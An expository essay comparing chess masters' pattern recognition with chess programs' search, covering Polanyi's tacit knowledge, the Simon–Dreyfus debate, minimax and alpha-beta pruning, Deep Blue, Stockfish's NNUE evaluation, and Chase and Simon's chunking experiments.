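# Expert intuition and brute-force search: pattern recognition in chess masters, chess programs and general machine intelligence

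## Two ways to find a good move

Strong chess players often see a good move almost as soon as they look at a position, and many cannot fully explain how they do it. Classical chess programs choose moves by examining far more positions than a person could. Psychologists, philosophers and computer scientists have compared the two approaches since the 1950s, partly to understand human skill and partly to learn what a machine would need to think well about things other than chess.

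Experienced chess players know many versions of the following position. Black has castled, so the king sits near the corner behind a row of pawns. White has a bishop aimed at one of those pawns, and a knight and queen ready to join the attack. The black knight that usually guards this area has moved away. After looking for a few seconds, a master suggests taking the pawn with the bishop, which gives check. The king captures the bishop, the knight gives check, the king steps back, the queen arrives, and Black is in serious trouble. If asked why the sacrifice works, the master may answer that it is the standard one. It is harder to explain why it looked sound here but would have looked wrong in a nearly identical position with one more defender.

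A program given the same position generates every legal move, every reply to each, and so on to some depth. It scores the positions at the ends of these lines and works backwards, assuming that each side picks the move that is best for itself. With about 30 legal moves at each turn, the five-move sequence just described is one of 30^5, or roughly 24 million. The program has to search somewhat deeper than five moves before the gain shows up in its scores and it also plays bishop takes pawn.

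An observer who sees only the move cannot tell which of the two methods produced it. In *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning*, a survey of recent chess research on people and machines, Ciancarini and Pareschi (2026) therefore did not accept strong moves alone as evidence that a player or program had looked ahead.

### The basic terms

Recognition means judging a position or finding a candidate move without working through future moves one by one. Search means working through possible moves and replies and comparing the positions they lead to. A ply is one move by one player, so the sacrifice above took five plies to describe. Brute-force search examines very many continuations and relies more on speed than on selecting a few promising ones. An evaluation function is a rule or network that scores a position without looking further ahead, and any search that stops before the end of the game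 needs one.

The two methods therefore differ less sharply than the two stories suggest. An evaluation function does a little pattern recognition at the end of every line, and the master checked a few moves ahead after spotting the sacrifice.

German has an everyday word for what the master seems to have: *Fingerspitzengefühl*, literally "fingertip feeling". It means a quick, sure feel for what a situation calls for, which its owner cannot fully explain. The linguist Kai von Fintel, in *Need just the right word*, explains it as a sixth sense for the right move in a difficult situation, though he means "move" figuratively. Germans often use the word for tact, and Whittle (2012), in *Word of the Week*, illustrates the lack of it with a man who asks his girlfriend whether she has put on weight. The Dutch have borrowed the word, and in a poll of readers of the language magazine Onze Taal, 1,011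 of 3,358 chose it as their favourite German loanword. None of these accounts traces the word to chess.

Philosophers use the term "tacit knowledge" for knowledge that a person shows in what they do but cannot fully put into words. The idea comes from Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy. Its best-known formulation, "we can know more than we can tell", is the starting point of Polanyi's *The Tacit Dimension* (2009), first published in 1966.

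Polanyi (1962), in *Tacit Knowing*, had already described how this might work. A person can attend to a thing, or rely on an awareness of it to attend to something else. A cyclist attends to the road and relies on many small muscular adjustments, and someone meeting a friend attends to the friend and relies on details of the face. People usually cannot list the things they rely on in this way. Polanyi took some of his evidence from police work. The British police kept a file of 550 facial features from which a witness could assemble a likeness of a suspect, but the composite was only one clue among others. When investigators showed the spy Klaus Fuchs photographs of his suspected accomplice, he hesitated, and he recognised the man only from a film of him walking about.

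Tacit knowledge can be conscious. Polanyi's example is a downhill skier who vividly feels how he is steering his body but could not state the principles that keep him upright. Polanyi also thought that a performer who attended completely to the elements of a skill would be unable to perform it. That seems too strong for chess, where masters routinely analyze the elements of a position and still play well. But he did accept that such analysis can deepen understanding, provided the learner puts the parts back together afterwards.

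On the machine side there is a further distinction. Symbolic processing applies explicit rules to items that stand for things. A chess program might contain the rule that a rook on a file without pawns earns a small bonus, and "rook" and "file" in that rule stand for things on the board. Sub-symbolic processing works through many numerical connections, none of which has a meaning of its own. Smolensky (1988), in *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, describes networks of simple units, each carrying a number called its activation. One unit influences another by its activation multiplied by the strength, or weight, of the connection between them:

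influence of unit *i* on unit *j* = activation of *i* × weight from *i* to *j*

Everything the network has learned is in its weights. A symbolic program would use one symbol for "rook", but a network of this kind typically uses a pattern of activity across many units, and no single unit has to correspond to a rook.

The distinction between search and recognition is separate from the distinction between symbolic and sub-symbolic methods. A program that looks up positions in a table of known moves recognises them by purely symbolic means, and a program can run a search while using a neural network to score positions.

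### Four claims about skill

Admirers of a chess master's intuition tend to combine four claims, each of which can be true without the others: that it is fast, that nobody can put it into words, that it follows no rules, and that it depends on having a body.

Speed is the easiest feature to separate from intuition. Most adults can answer "seven times eight" at once and explain that they learned it from a table at school. A taxonomist may study a beetle for an afternoon and classify it correctly, yet still be unable to say which features decided the classification. Polanyi used taxonomists as an example of experts who learn through years of practice what no book could teach them, and his example doesn't require them to be quick.

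A skill that cannot be put into words may still follow rules. The London School of Economics paper *Tacit Knowledge* quotes Polanyi's earlier view that skilled performers observe "a set of rules which are not known as such" to them. Cyclists, for example, balance by a rule that hardly any of them could state. *Does the Eye Know Calculus* cites the psychologist Philip Johnson-Laird for this rule, which is to turn the handlebars so that the curvature of the path is proportional to the angle of unbalance divided by the square of the speed. At twice the speed, the same lean requires a quarter of the curvature.

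The cyclist's behaviour can fit the rule without the cyclist *following* it, just as a falling stone conforms to the law of gravity without using it. The cyclist's nervous system might contain something like the rule and apply it outside awareness, or it might simply have a structure that produces behaviour fitting the rule. Either way, the cyclist would ride the same and be equally unable to explain it. In Smolensky's account of networks, the answer can also depend on the level of description. A network may behave at a higher level as if it applied rules one after another, while at a lower level there are only numbers affecting other numbers. A master's play might likewise fit the maxim "develop your pieces before you attack" without the master ever consulting it.

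Polanyi called the rules of skill "unspecifiable", and *Tacit Knowledge* points out that this can mean either that a skill works without anyone specifying its rules or that nobody could ever specify them. Only the second, stronger reading would rule out a programmed imitation of the skill. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that if a machine produces the same behaviour as a person by rules that we can write down, we may infer that the person tacitly knows those rules. *Tacit Knowledge* replies that a mechanical watch and a quartz watch do the same job by such different means that taking one apart would reveal little about the other. This reply seems right, and chess strongly supports it. The master and the program agreed on the bishop sacrifice, but the fact that the program went through 24 million sequences is no evidence that the master did.

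The claim about bodies can be separated from the others just as easily. A skill is embodied if it depends on having a body that senses and acts in the world. Tying an unfamiliar knot from printed instructions is explicit and rule-governed, but it is also embodied because it takes hands. Choosing a chess move does not seem embodied at first sight, since a player can dictate moves from an armchair. Polanyi would have objected that all understanding rests on the body. He liked the example of a blind man's stick. A beginner feels it jerk against the hand, but a practised user feels the objects at its tip, and Polanyi thought people come to understand everything else by relying on their bodies in a similar way. Even if he was right about how every chess master comes to know things, something without a body might still be able to play as well by other means.

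### Why chess became the test case

Ciancarini and Pareschi trace the scientific use of chess to two parallel lines of research. Psychologists, starting with Adriaan de Groot, studied how experts perceive a position and choose a move, while engineers, starting with Claude Shannon, studied how a machine could do it. Chess gave both groups the same problem, with two useful properties, each rare among human skills of comparable depth. Its rules define exactly which moves are legal, and every game ends in a win, a loss or a draw, so no judges are needed to decide who did better.

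Chess is also far too large to solve by listing every possible game. Shannon estimated that a move by White and a reply by Black together offer about a thousand possibilities, and that a typical game lasts about 40 such pairs, which makes 1,000^40, or 10^120, possible games. The programming magazine Dr. Dobb's notes that this figure, the Shannon number, exceeds the number of atoms in the known universe. Many games pass through the same positions, so the number of positions is much smaller, about 10^43 on Shannon's own estimate. A machine that checked a billion of them every second would still need more than 10^26 years. Noughts and crosses would have made a poor test because a program can list every game, whereas in chess both people and machines have to judge positions whose outcome they cannot calculate.

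Chess also has an unusually good measure of skill. The Elo rating, which takes its name from the physicist Arpad Elo, is a number for playing strength. If a win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0, a player's expected score in one game is

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400))

where *D* is the player's rating minus the opponent's. Equal ratings give an expected score of 0.5. A player rated 200 points above the opponent has an expected score of 1 / (1 + 10^(−0.5)), or about 0.76, which over ten games comes to between seven and eight points. The formula is silent on how many of those points come from draws: five wins and five draws make 7.5, and so do seven wins, one draw and two losses. After each game the rating moves up or down in proportion to the gap between the actual score and the expected one.

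The formula uses only the differences between ratings. If a club added 500 points to every member's rating, the formula's predictions for games between members would stay the same. A rating therefore has meaning only within the pool of opponents in which the player earned it. A program rated 2800 against other programs, a grandmaster rated 2800 by the International Chess Federation and an account rated 2800 on a website may differ greatly in strength, and only games between players from different pools can show by how much.

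### Simon and Dreyfus

Herbert Simon was one of two men who did much to shape the argument about chess and intuition. He worked on economics, psychology and computing, and won both the Turing Award and the Nobel prize in economics. He held that a master's recognition is a kind of memory lookup. In his view, the master has stored a great many patterns (later work calls them chunks), each with plausible moves attached, and a program can model how the patterns are stored and retrieved.

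Simon told a banquet of operations researchers in Pittsburgh on 14 November 1957 that within ten years "a digital computer will be the world's chess champion", unless the rules kept it out. He had prepared the address with his colleague Allen Newell, and it was published as Simon and Newell (1958), *Heuristic Problem Solving*. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints long passages, including three companion forecasts, about mathematical theorems, music and psychological theory, and the broader assertion that "intuition, insight, and learning are no longer exclusive possessions of humans". The mathematician Richard Bellman objected in print. According to the summary in Simon and Newell's *Letter to the Editor—Reply* (1958), he found the predictions incorrect, irresponsible and sensationalist.

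The chess prediction was off by thirty years. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, mainly by searching enormous numbers of positions. The chess program that Newell and Simon built with Cliff Shaw in the late 1950s was meant to imitate human masters, and it took more than an hour per move, according to Dr. Dobb's. Simon still called the four predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" in an email exchange, Rapaport and Simon's *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (1998), and said he would make them again in the equivalent position.

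The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus thought the whole programme was mistaken. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), he argued that digital programs leave out ways of handling information that people depend on. One of these is "fringe consciousness", a background awareness that guides attention without being its focus. He came to believe that expert skill is embodied, and that it is holistic, meaning that the expert grasps a situation as a whole instead of assembling it from parts.

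Dreyfus and Simon both thought that chess masters recognize first and calculate second. In a passage quoted in course slides from Rose-Hulman (2024), Dreyfus says the player begins to "count out" moves only after having "zeroed in" on part of the board. He and Simon disagreed about what happens during recognition and whether a digital computer could ever do the same.

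## How a chess program searches

Dreyfus and Simon agreed that a chess master recognises patterns before calculating moves. A classical chess program reverses this order, calculating lines of moves first and then evaluating the positions they lead to. *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (Shannon, 1950) described this design before anyone had run a chess program on a computer, and the strongest programs of 2026 still use most of its parts.

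Shannon began with Nim, a game that needs almost no looking ahead. Two players take turns removing matches from piles. If the pile sizes are written in binary, one under another, and every column has an even number of ones, the player to move is lost against correct play. A machine that applies this rule to the position after each of its legal moves plays perfectly, and Westinghouse exhibited one at a World's Fair. Nobody has such a rule for chess, and Shannon doubted that anyone would find one. A chess program can only score positions roughly, so it looks ahead to compensate.

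### Looking ahead and passing the scores back

The program first lists its legal moves. For a bishop, it steps outward along each diagonal, adding a move for every empty square, until it reaches the edge of the board, a piece of its own, or an enemy piece it can capture. It treats the other pieces in similar ways and discards any move that would leave its own king in check. Then it makes the first move in memory, lists the opponent's replies, makes the first of those, and continues to a chosen depth.

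At that depth the evaluation function takes over. Shannon offered this one as an illustration:

score = 200 × kings + 9 × queens + 5 × rooks + 3 × (bishops and knights) + pawns − 0.5 × weak pawns + 0.1 × legal moves

Each word in the formula stands for White's number minus Black's. A pawn is weak if it is doubled, backward or isolated, and it counts twice if it has two of these faults. If White has given up a knight for two pawns and has eight more legal moves than Black, the score is −3 + 2 + 0.8 = −0.2, which is close to level. The king is worth 200, so its loss outweighs everything else. Shannon called the 0.5 and the 0.1 rough estimates. He described the maxims behind the formula as generalisations from many games, and said that a particular position could contradict any of them.

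The program uses the scores at the ends of its lines to choose its first move. Suppose it has two moves, A and B, and looks two plies ahead. The opponent has three replies to A, which lead to positions worth 3, 5 and 4 to the program. The opponent will pick the one worth 3, so A is worth 3. The replies to B lead to positions worth 2, 6 and 8, so B is worth 2. The program therefore plays A. B could lead to the highest score, 8, but the opponent would not choose that reply.

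This procedure is called minimax. In a deeper tree, the program applies it at every level, working backwards from the ends of the branches. A position takes the highest value among its successors if it is the program's turn, and the lowest if it is the opponent's. In Shannon's example, the program had three moves, each with three possible replies. The moves scored +1, −7 and −6, so the program chose the first.

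### Leaving out moves that cannot matter

A program can reach the same decision with less work. After scoring A at 3, it turns to B and finds that the first reply leads to a position worth 2. The opponent can therefore hold B to 2 or less, so B cannot beat A and the program can skip the other replies. It has scored four positions where plain minimax scored six. Programmers call this alpha-beta pruning, after the two numbers that the program carries through the tree: the best result it can already guarantee itself, and the best the opponent can guarantee in return. The program drops any line that falls outside those limits.

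The pruning requires no knowledge of chess and leaves out only positions that could not have changed the choice of move. It saves far more in a larger tree. With 35 legal moves in every position, a search of six plies ends in 35^6, or about 1.84 billion, positions, of which alpha-beta can examine as few as 85,749.

That figure comes from counting the end positions needed to prove which move is best. To show that a move guarantees at least a certain score, the program needs one good move at each of its own turns, but it must consider every move by the opponent. Three of the six plies belong to the opponent, so this takes 35^3, or 42,875, end positions. To show that no move guarantees a higher score, the program needs one good reply at each of the opponent's turns, but it must consider every move of its own, which takes another 42,875. The two sets share one end position, reached when both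 sides play their best moves, so the total is 42,875 + 42,875 − 1 = 85,749.

The program achieves this only if it examines the best move first in every position where the order matters. If it examines B before A in the small tree, it has nothing to compare B with, so it scores all three replies and gets 2. It then scores all three replies to A, since none of them drops to 2, and so it skips nothing. It also skips nothing if it starts with A but examines B's replies in the order 8, 6, 2. A six-ply search still ends in 1.84 billion positions with the worst possible ordering, and in very roughly nine million with moves in random order. A program with time for 1.84 billion end positions can search six plies without pruning, or almost eleven with perfect ordering.

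So a program needs to guess well which move is best before searching it. Some of this guessing is a simple form of recognition. A program may try captures first, especially those in which a less valuable piece takes a more valuable one. Another such rule, given by the philosopher Tim van Gelder in *Into the Deep Blue Yonder* (1997), is to look for checkmate by starting with the moves that leave the opponent the fewest replies. Programs also order moves using earlier calculation. In iterative deepening, a program searches one ply, then two, then three, each time starting with the moves that did best in the previous round. Each further ply multiplies the work, so repeating the shallow searches adds little to the total.

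### Why the programs modelled on masters lost

Shannon, who did not know about alpha-beta, estimated that a full search of three moves by each side would take about a billion evaluations. At a millionth of a second each, which he thought very optimistic, the machine would need more than 16 minutes for a move and would still play weakly. He used the name "Type A" for programs that follow every line to the same depth. He compared this kind of search with that of a master who considered 44 positions in all when de Groot asked him to think aloud.

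Shannon's alternative, Type B, was a selective program. It would use one rule to decide whether a position was calm enough to score and another to decide whether a move was worth exploring. The second rule would give high marks to checks, captures and attacks and middling marks to defensive moves, and the pass mark would rise as the program searched deeper. Shannon warned that this rule must not throw out moves that merely look bad, such as leaving a piece where the opponent can take it, because those moves are often very strong. One example is the bishop sacrifice at the beginning of the previous section, which Shannon listed among the standard situations that a master knows. A rule against giving up bishops would have removed it before any search could show that it worked.

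According to the Chess Programming Wiki's *Claude Shannon*, selective programs remained more popular until the 1970s, when faster machines and better algorithms let Type A programs overtake them. In 1980 Belle, a machine built for fast search, convincingly beat Chaos, one of the few selective programs left, in a playoff for the computer world championship. Tony Marsland's survey *Computer Chess and Search* describes this result as perhaps the best evidence up to then that deeper search more than makes up for missing knowledge. The next champion, Cray Blitz, had started as a selective program that discarded some moves in every position, but the time this saved was often not worth the risk.

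One playoff is weak evidence, but there is a good reason to expect its result. Bad move ordering wastes time, whereas a program that discards the right move can't recover it by searching faster. Selection errors also accumulate. Suppose a selection rule keeps the critical move 95 percent of the time at each ply, and its errors at different plies are independent. The probability that the critical line survives six plies is then 0.95^6, or about 74 percent, so the rule would lose the right line in about one position in four.

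The selection rules were also hard to write. Shannon pointed out that a person can learn a general idea from one or two examples, whereas a machine needs an exact and fully explicit description with all the exceptions. Masters have trouble giving one because so much of what they know is tacit, and what they do say does not always help. Feng-hsiung Hsu, who built the chess machine Deep Thought and later Deep Blue, told a conference panel that capable players had revised Deep Thought's evaluation function several times without much improvement, and had sometimes made it worse (Levinson, Hsu and colleagues, 1991, *The Current and Future Role of Chess in Artificial Intelligence*). He proposed specifying only which features mattered, such as isolated pawns, and letting statistics from good games set most of the weights.

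The panel's chairman, Robert Levinson, was less sure that the contest had been fair. He said fast alpha-beta search had been so successful that people had tried little else. His own program, Morph, looked one ply ahead and scored positions by patterns of attack and defence that it had collected from its own games. This was much closer to the psychologists' picture of a master. Selection by hand-written rules had lost by 1991, on the computers of the time, but that is little evidence about selection that a machine learns for itself.

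Shannon had favoured Type B, but he also gave the best explanation of why Type A won. He thought that because computers were fast and accurate but poor at recognition, a program should calculate more "brutally" than a person does.

### The edge of the search

A search that stops at a fixed depth can stop in the middle of an exchange. If the last ply is a queen taking a pawn that another pawn defends, the evaluation function gives +1 for the extra pawn. On the next ply the other pawn takes the queen, and the true balance is −8. Shannon's rule was to score only quiescent positions, meaning those with no exchange in progress. Later programs apply this rule with a quiescence search, which continues past the depth limit, examining captures and sometimes checks, until the position is quiet. Since captures are optional, the side to move may also accept the current score at any point.

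Quiescence search deals with unfinished exchanges, but it does not solve a broader weakness that programmers call the horizon problem. Suppose the program searches six plies ahead and its trapped bishop will be captured on the sixth. If the program sacrifices a pawn, the opponent must use a move to take it, which delays the loss of the bishop to the eighth ply. The score at the sixth ply is then −1 instead of −3, so the program gives up the pawn, and a couple of moves later it loses the bishop as well. Quiescence search may not help, because it examines only captures and the opponent may still need a quiet move to attack the bishop before capturing it.

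The usual remedy is to search deeper wherever the play is forcing, for example after a check or when there is only one good reply. These extensions restore some of the selectivity of Shannon's Type B strategy without its main danger. The program still examines every move to the basic depth and searches a few of them further, so a badly chosen extension wastes time but doesn't discard the right move.

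### Deep Blue and the label "brute force"

By 1991 fast alpha-beta search with selective extensions was the standard design, and experts disagreed about how far it would go. On the same panel, Jonathan Schaeffer said that conventional methods would be inadequate to beat the world champion in a match "for a long time to come". Marsland expected the champion to lose an informal game within ten years and a twelve-game match within twenty-five. Six years later, Deep Blue won a six-game match against Kasparov, the world champion, by 3½ points to 2½. Such a narrow margin over six games is weak evidence of which was stronger.

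Hsu (1999) recalls in *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* that one of the project's original goals was to find out what would happen if a machine like Belle ran a thousand times faster. With 35 moves in each position, a thousandfold increase in speed adds only about two plies to a search without pruning, and about four to a search with perfectly ordered alpha-beta pruning.

The 1997 machine used 480 custom chips. In *Deep Blue*, Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001) credit its success to these chips and to parallel processing at more than one level, a strong emphasis on search extensions, a complex evaluation function and a database of grandmaster games. The evaluation function had about 8,000 features, including ones for pins, trapped pieces, passed pawns and king safety, and a grandmaster advised the team on it. During the match the machine searched an average of about 126 million positions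 a second, or about 23 billion in three minutes.

The program's win depended on pruning as well as speed. Without pruning, a program that examined 23 billion end positions would search between six and seven plies deep. With perfectly ordered alpha-beta pruning, it would reach twelve. Close to half the depth available at that speed therefore comes from skipping positions, even before counting extensions.

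Van Gelder went further and argued that it was seriously wrong to picture Deep Blue as a stupid number cruncher. He wrote that no conceivable machine could play well by searching mindlessly, because the number of lines grows explosively, so good play must depend on rules of thumb drawn from experience of the game. He thereby credited chess knowledge with some of the reduction in search that is due to logic. Alpha-beta ignores most of the tree for the same reason that B's other replies were irrelevant, and that reason would hold in any two-player game of this kind. Deep Blue used chess knowledge to order moves, to choose which lines to extend and, above all, to score the positions at the end of them.

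Deep Blue still deserves the label "brute force", since it relied far more on speed than on selecting which moves to examine. But it also had a large stock of explicit, symbolic chess knowledge in its 8,000 features. These features were much cruder than a master's judgement, and Deep Blue compensated by searching more deeply.

### What 1997 did to Dreyfus's argument

Dreyfus had argued in the 1960s that digital computers would not get this far. Seymour Papert, a mathematician who worked on artificial intelligence at MIT while Dreyfus taught philosophy there, quoted the relevant passages at length in order to attack them in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968). Dreyfus divided intelligent activity into four areas and thought digital computers could handle only two. He placed draughts in one of those two, but chess in an area of systems with exact rules and too many possibilities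 to enumerate. He argued that a chess program could not follow every branch far enough to tell which ones deserved more attention, and that if it left some out, it might miss the one that mattered. He thought significant progress would require an entirely different sort of computer, of which the brain was the only known example.

Selective programs did have this trouble, but Dreyfus mistakenly treated it as a barrier for every possible program. He did not allow for pruning that is guaranteed to be safe, and he gave little attention to computing capacity. Papert complained that Dreyfus never asked what a computer with a thousand or a million times the capacity might do. Hsu later set out to answer much the same question by building such a machine.

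In 1967 Papert arranged for Dreyfus to play a chess program by Richard Greenblatt of MIT, and Dreyfus lost. A newsletter printed the game under his own phrase, "no chess program can play even amateur chess". Dreyfus protested that he had been describing the programs of the day, not making a prediction. That is a fair defence of the sentence, but not of the boundary he drew between what computers can and cannot do. Papert thought Dreyfus had two possible responses. He could admit that Greenblatt's program was a significant development, which would mean that his way of locating the boundary had failed. Or he could deny that it was significant because it had won no world championship and did not think like a human being. The first of those objections no longer held after 1997, when the program Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov.

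The second view, that Deep Blue's victory showed only performance, is still held. Van Gelder reports that people compared the match to a pole-vaulter competing against a helicopter. On this view, Deep Blue carried out a vast number of simple calculations, none of which required understanding, and it could not even play draughts.

This fails as a defence of what Dreyfus wrote in the 1960s. In a passage Papert quotes, Dreyfus said he was arguing that intelligent *behaviour* "cannot be exhibited by" a digital computer, and winning a match against the world champion is behaviour, whatever goes on inside the machine. As a separate claim about understanding it may well be right, but a match result can't settle it. Particular positions provide better evidence. Schaeffer said in 1991 that it was still very easy to set up a position in which a program had no idea what was going on, and that making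 it a thousand times faster would not help. Marsland described one type of position, in which the remaining pieces can hardly move and a player can make progress only by giving up material now for a gain too far ahead for any feasible search to find. Someone who grasps the structure of such a position can find the plan, while a program that searches without grasping it will move its pieces aimlessly. Such failures make "understanding" at least partly testable, and the 1997 result doesn't imply that they had gone away.

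The result also left Dreyfus's account of human masters where it was, because Deep Blue did not copy a master's thinking.

### Stockfish

The best-known descendant of these programs is Stockfish, a free program developed by volunteers. It still searches with alpha-beta, but now scores positions with a type of neural network called NNUE, for "efficiently updatable neural network". NNUE came from programs that play shogi, the Japanese relative of chess, in 2018 (Tang, Davulcu and colleagues, *PAWN*, 2026).

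NNUE networks are designed for speed, because a large network would evaluate each position better but so slowly that the search would lose much of its depth. The input to an NNUE network is a long list of simple facts about which pieces stand where, and a single move changes only a few of them. The program therefore keeps running totals for the first and largest layer. After a move, it subtracts the weights of the facts that no longer hold, adds the weights of the new ones, and recomputes only the small remaining layers. The program still searches symbolically, by generating legal moves and comparing evaluations, but the network's evaluation of the position at the end of each line is sub-symbolic.

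Stockfish adopted the network in version 12, in September 2020. The Computer Chess Index (2026) rates that version 168 Elo points above its predecessor in its fastest games, 105 points above it in slower ones and 90 in the slowest. The previous version had gained between 29 and 61 points over its own predecessor. Better evaluation plausibly helps most when there is least time to search, but strong programs also draw more often in slow games, which compresses the differences. In 2024, the Stockfish developers removed the old hand-written evaluation in version 16.1. Later that year they reported that version 17 could analyse games at least six times faster than version 14 at about the same quality, so a good part of the progress has come from using the same hardware more efficiently.

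The current version, Stockfish 19, is up to 44 Elo points stronger than version 18 and wins more than three times as many game pairs as it loses in matches between them, according to its release notes. The developers trained its network on hundreds of billions of positions scored by a strong network from Leela, a program that is modelled on DeepMind's AlphaZero and uses Monte Carlo tree search instead of alpha-beta.

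Estimates of Stockfish's strength vary by source. Tang and colleagues rate version 18 at 3692 and the original at 2747. By the Elo formula, the original would expect to score less than half a point in a hundred games against version 18. The Computer Chess Index rates version 18 between 3553 and 3665, depending on the time allowed. *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* (Banks, 2026) gives it 3829 on one list and 4093 on another, which uses shuffled starting positions. On the second list, a program called Reckless is rated eight points higher, which is within the margin of error. Testing of version 19 for the lists was only just starting at that point. Its 44-point gain comes from games against version 18 and can't simply be added to any of these ratings.

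## How stored patterns give a master the first move

Human players look at very few positions compared with the programs just described, so much depends on which ones they look at. Adriaan de Groot asked players of different strengths to think aloud while they chose a move in an unfamiliar position, and published the results in Dutch in 1946. Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, report that he found no large differences in how far ahead the players looked or how they searched. Masters considered about as many moves as weaker players, perhaps fewer, but they tended to come up with the right ones, while weaker players spent much of their time on the consequences of bad moves.

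De Groot also tested memory by showing his players a position from a grandmaster game for about five seconds and asking them to reconstruct it. Grandmasters and masters typically put 23 or 24 of 25 pieces on the right squares, and scores dropped sharply below master level. *Expertise-dependent perceptual performance in chess tasks with varying complexity* (Küchelmann, Velentzas and colleagues, 2022) notes that critics have objected to his small sample, statistics and choice of participants. The memory result has held up very well since, but his result about search has held up less well, because later researchers found that stronger players do search more deeply.

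### From a pattern to a move

Simon and his colleague William Chase explained both of de Groot's results by the chunks that masters have stored in memory. A chunk is a familiar group of pieces remembered as a single unit, much as a practised reader takes in a whole word at once. Masters remember a position easily because it breaks up into a few known chunks, and they think of good moves because they associate many chunks with particular moves.

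In *Expertise and Intuition*, Gobet and Chassy call the link between chunk and move a production, a condition paired with an action. The condition is a pattern on the board, and the action is a move or plan that has often been good when that pattern was present. In one of their examples, a pawn formation on the king's side suggests an attack with a bishop sacrifice, like the one described in the first section. On this account, the master looks at Black's castled king, the king and pawns match a stored chunk, and "bishop takes pawn" comes to mind. If Black had one more defender nearby, the pieces might match a different chunk with different moves attached. That would explain why the sacrifice looks right in one position and wrong in a nearly identical one, even to a master who cannot say why.

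The master remembers the sacrifice, which someone once had to work out slowly. The remembered move is only one that is often good in similar positions, so the master still has to check it. Each position the master imagines while checking contains patterns of its own, and these suggest further moves.

### The recall experiment

To find out what the chunks were, Chase and Simon tested a master, a Class A player (a strong amateur) and a beginner. The master seems to have been Hans Berliner, who also wrote chess programs and whom they thank for his "masterful performance as a subject".

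In the memory task, a player saw a position for five seconds and then rebuilt it on an empty board. If the result contained mistakes, the player cleared the board and tried again after another five-second look. In a second task, the player copied a position that stayed in view, glancing at it as often as necessary. In each task, every player worked through five middlegame positions, five endgames and four boards with randomly placed pieces. The table gives the average number of pieces each player placed correctly after the first five-second look.

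| Position | Master | Class A player | Beginner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middlegame (24–26 pieces) | 16 | 8 | 4 |
| Endgame (12–15 pieces) | 8 | 7 | 4 |
| Scrambled middlegame | 2 | 2.5 | 3 |

The master's 16 pieces were well short of the 23 or 24 in de Groot's study. Chase and Simon suspected that their choice of positions explained the gap, because they had taken some from the middle of an exchange. The master complained that he couldn't get the "sense" of those. With nine calmer positions from a puzzle book, he placed 81 percent of the pieces correctly, against 49 percent for the Class A player and 33 percent for the beginner. He recognised the actual game in four of the nine, always within a second, but he scored 83 percent on those four and 79 percent on the others, so he was not simply remembering particular games.

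To find the boundaries between chunks, Chase and Simon timed the gap between each piece a player put down and the next. Two pieces placed within two seconds of each other tended to be related in several ways, such as standing on neighbouring squares, sharing a colour or type, or one defending the other. Pieces separated by a longer gap were related little more often than pairs picked at random. The copying task gave nearly the same pattern when the researchers compared pieces placed after a single glance with pieces placed on either side of a new glance. This agreement between two tasks is the paper's best evidence that chunks are real units and not just a product of the two-second rule.

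Of the 77 chunks the master produced in 14 positions, 60 were ordinary patterns: pawn chains, castled kings with their pawns, or clusters of pieces of one colour. Some were more abstract, such as a queen and rook attacking the enemy king from different squares.

One prediction failed. If short-term memory holds a fixed number of chunks, the master should have recalled larger chunks than the other two players, but no more of them. His chunks were larger, but he also recalled more of them, between seven and eight per middlegame position compared with between five and six for the others. Chase and Simon suggested that he might have organised his chunks into some larger structure, or worked out where some of the pieces stood from general knowledge.

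### What survives on a scrambled board

The scrambled boards tested general memory. Since the master did no better on them than the beginner, Chase and Simon concluded that his memory was ordinary apart from his store of chess patterns. Textbooks later taught that experts lose their whole advantage when the material is random.

Stronger players do remember scrambled boards slightly better than weaker ones. *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill* (Gobet and Simon, 1996) collects 13 experiments with such boards, and the strongest group beat the weakest in 12 of them. If skill made no difference, a result at least that lopsided would occur less than twice in a thousand times. The one exception was the 1973 experiment, which had a single master. The advantage is roughly one extra piece for every 400 Elo points, compared with about five extra pieces on boards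 from real games. Experts in other fields have a similar advantage. *Experts’ memory superiority for domain-specific random material generalizes across fields of expertise* (Sala and Gobet, 2016) combines 28 groups of people from chess, music, programming and other fields. The correlation between expertise and memory for random material was 0.41, or 0.29 after a correction for weak results that had probably gone unpublished.

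Chunks can explain why masters remember even scrambled boards better than weaker players do. A scrambled board still contains a few small, familiar groups of pieces by chance, and a player who knows more groups will spot more of them. The experiments do not rule out that masters also know the geometry of the board better or have tricks for coping with odd positions. Guessing is a less likely explanation, since in one of the experiments masters put fewer pieces on wrong squares than weaker players did. The result is hard to explain if experts see a position only as a whole, because a scrambled board has no meaningful whole.

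PsyPost's *Pattern recognition drives early chess skill development* describes a newer experiment in which even beginners remembered more from real positions than from random ones after seeing each of 40 boards for five seconds.

### How many chunks

A master is usually estimated to know about 50,000 chunks, roughly as many as the words an educated person knows. Nobody has counted a master's chunks. Gobet explains in *Chunks* that Simon and Kevin Gilmartin reached the estimate by computer simulation and mathematical extrapolation. Their program never recalled positions as well as a master, so they estimated how many more chunks it would have needed.

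The psychologist Dennis Holding thought the estimated number of chunks was far too high. He argued that it would halve if one chunk could stand for the same formation in either colour, and fall further if that chunk could also stand for the formation anywhere on the board. Gobet and Simon (1996), in *Recall of random and distorted chess positions*, tested this with mirror images. Reflecting a position moves the pieces to different squares but keeps all the relations between them. If chunks recorded only relations, players should have remembered the reflected positions as well as the originals.

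In one experiment, twenty-five players recalled chess positions less accurately when the left and right sides of the board were swapped. They saw normal positions and positions flipped left to right, top to bottom, or both ways. Masters placed about 77 percent of the pieces correctly when left and right were in their usual places, and about 63 percent when they were swapped. Across all the players, the swap reduced accuracy by an average of 10.3 percentage points. It reduced the accuracy of a program that stored every pattern with its exact squares by 11.4 points.

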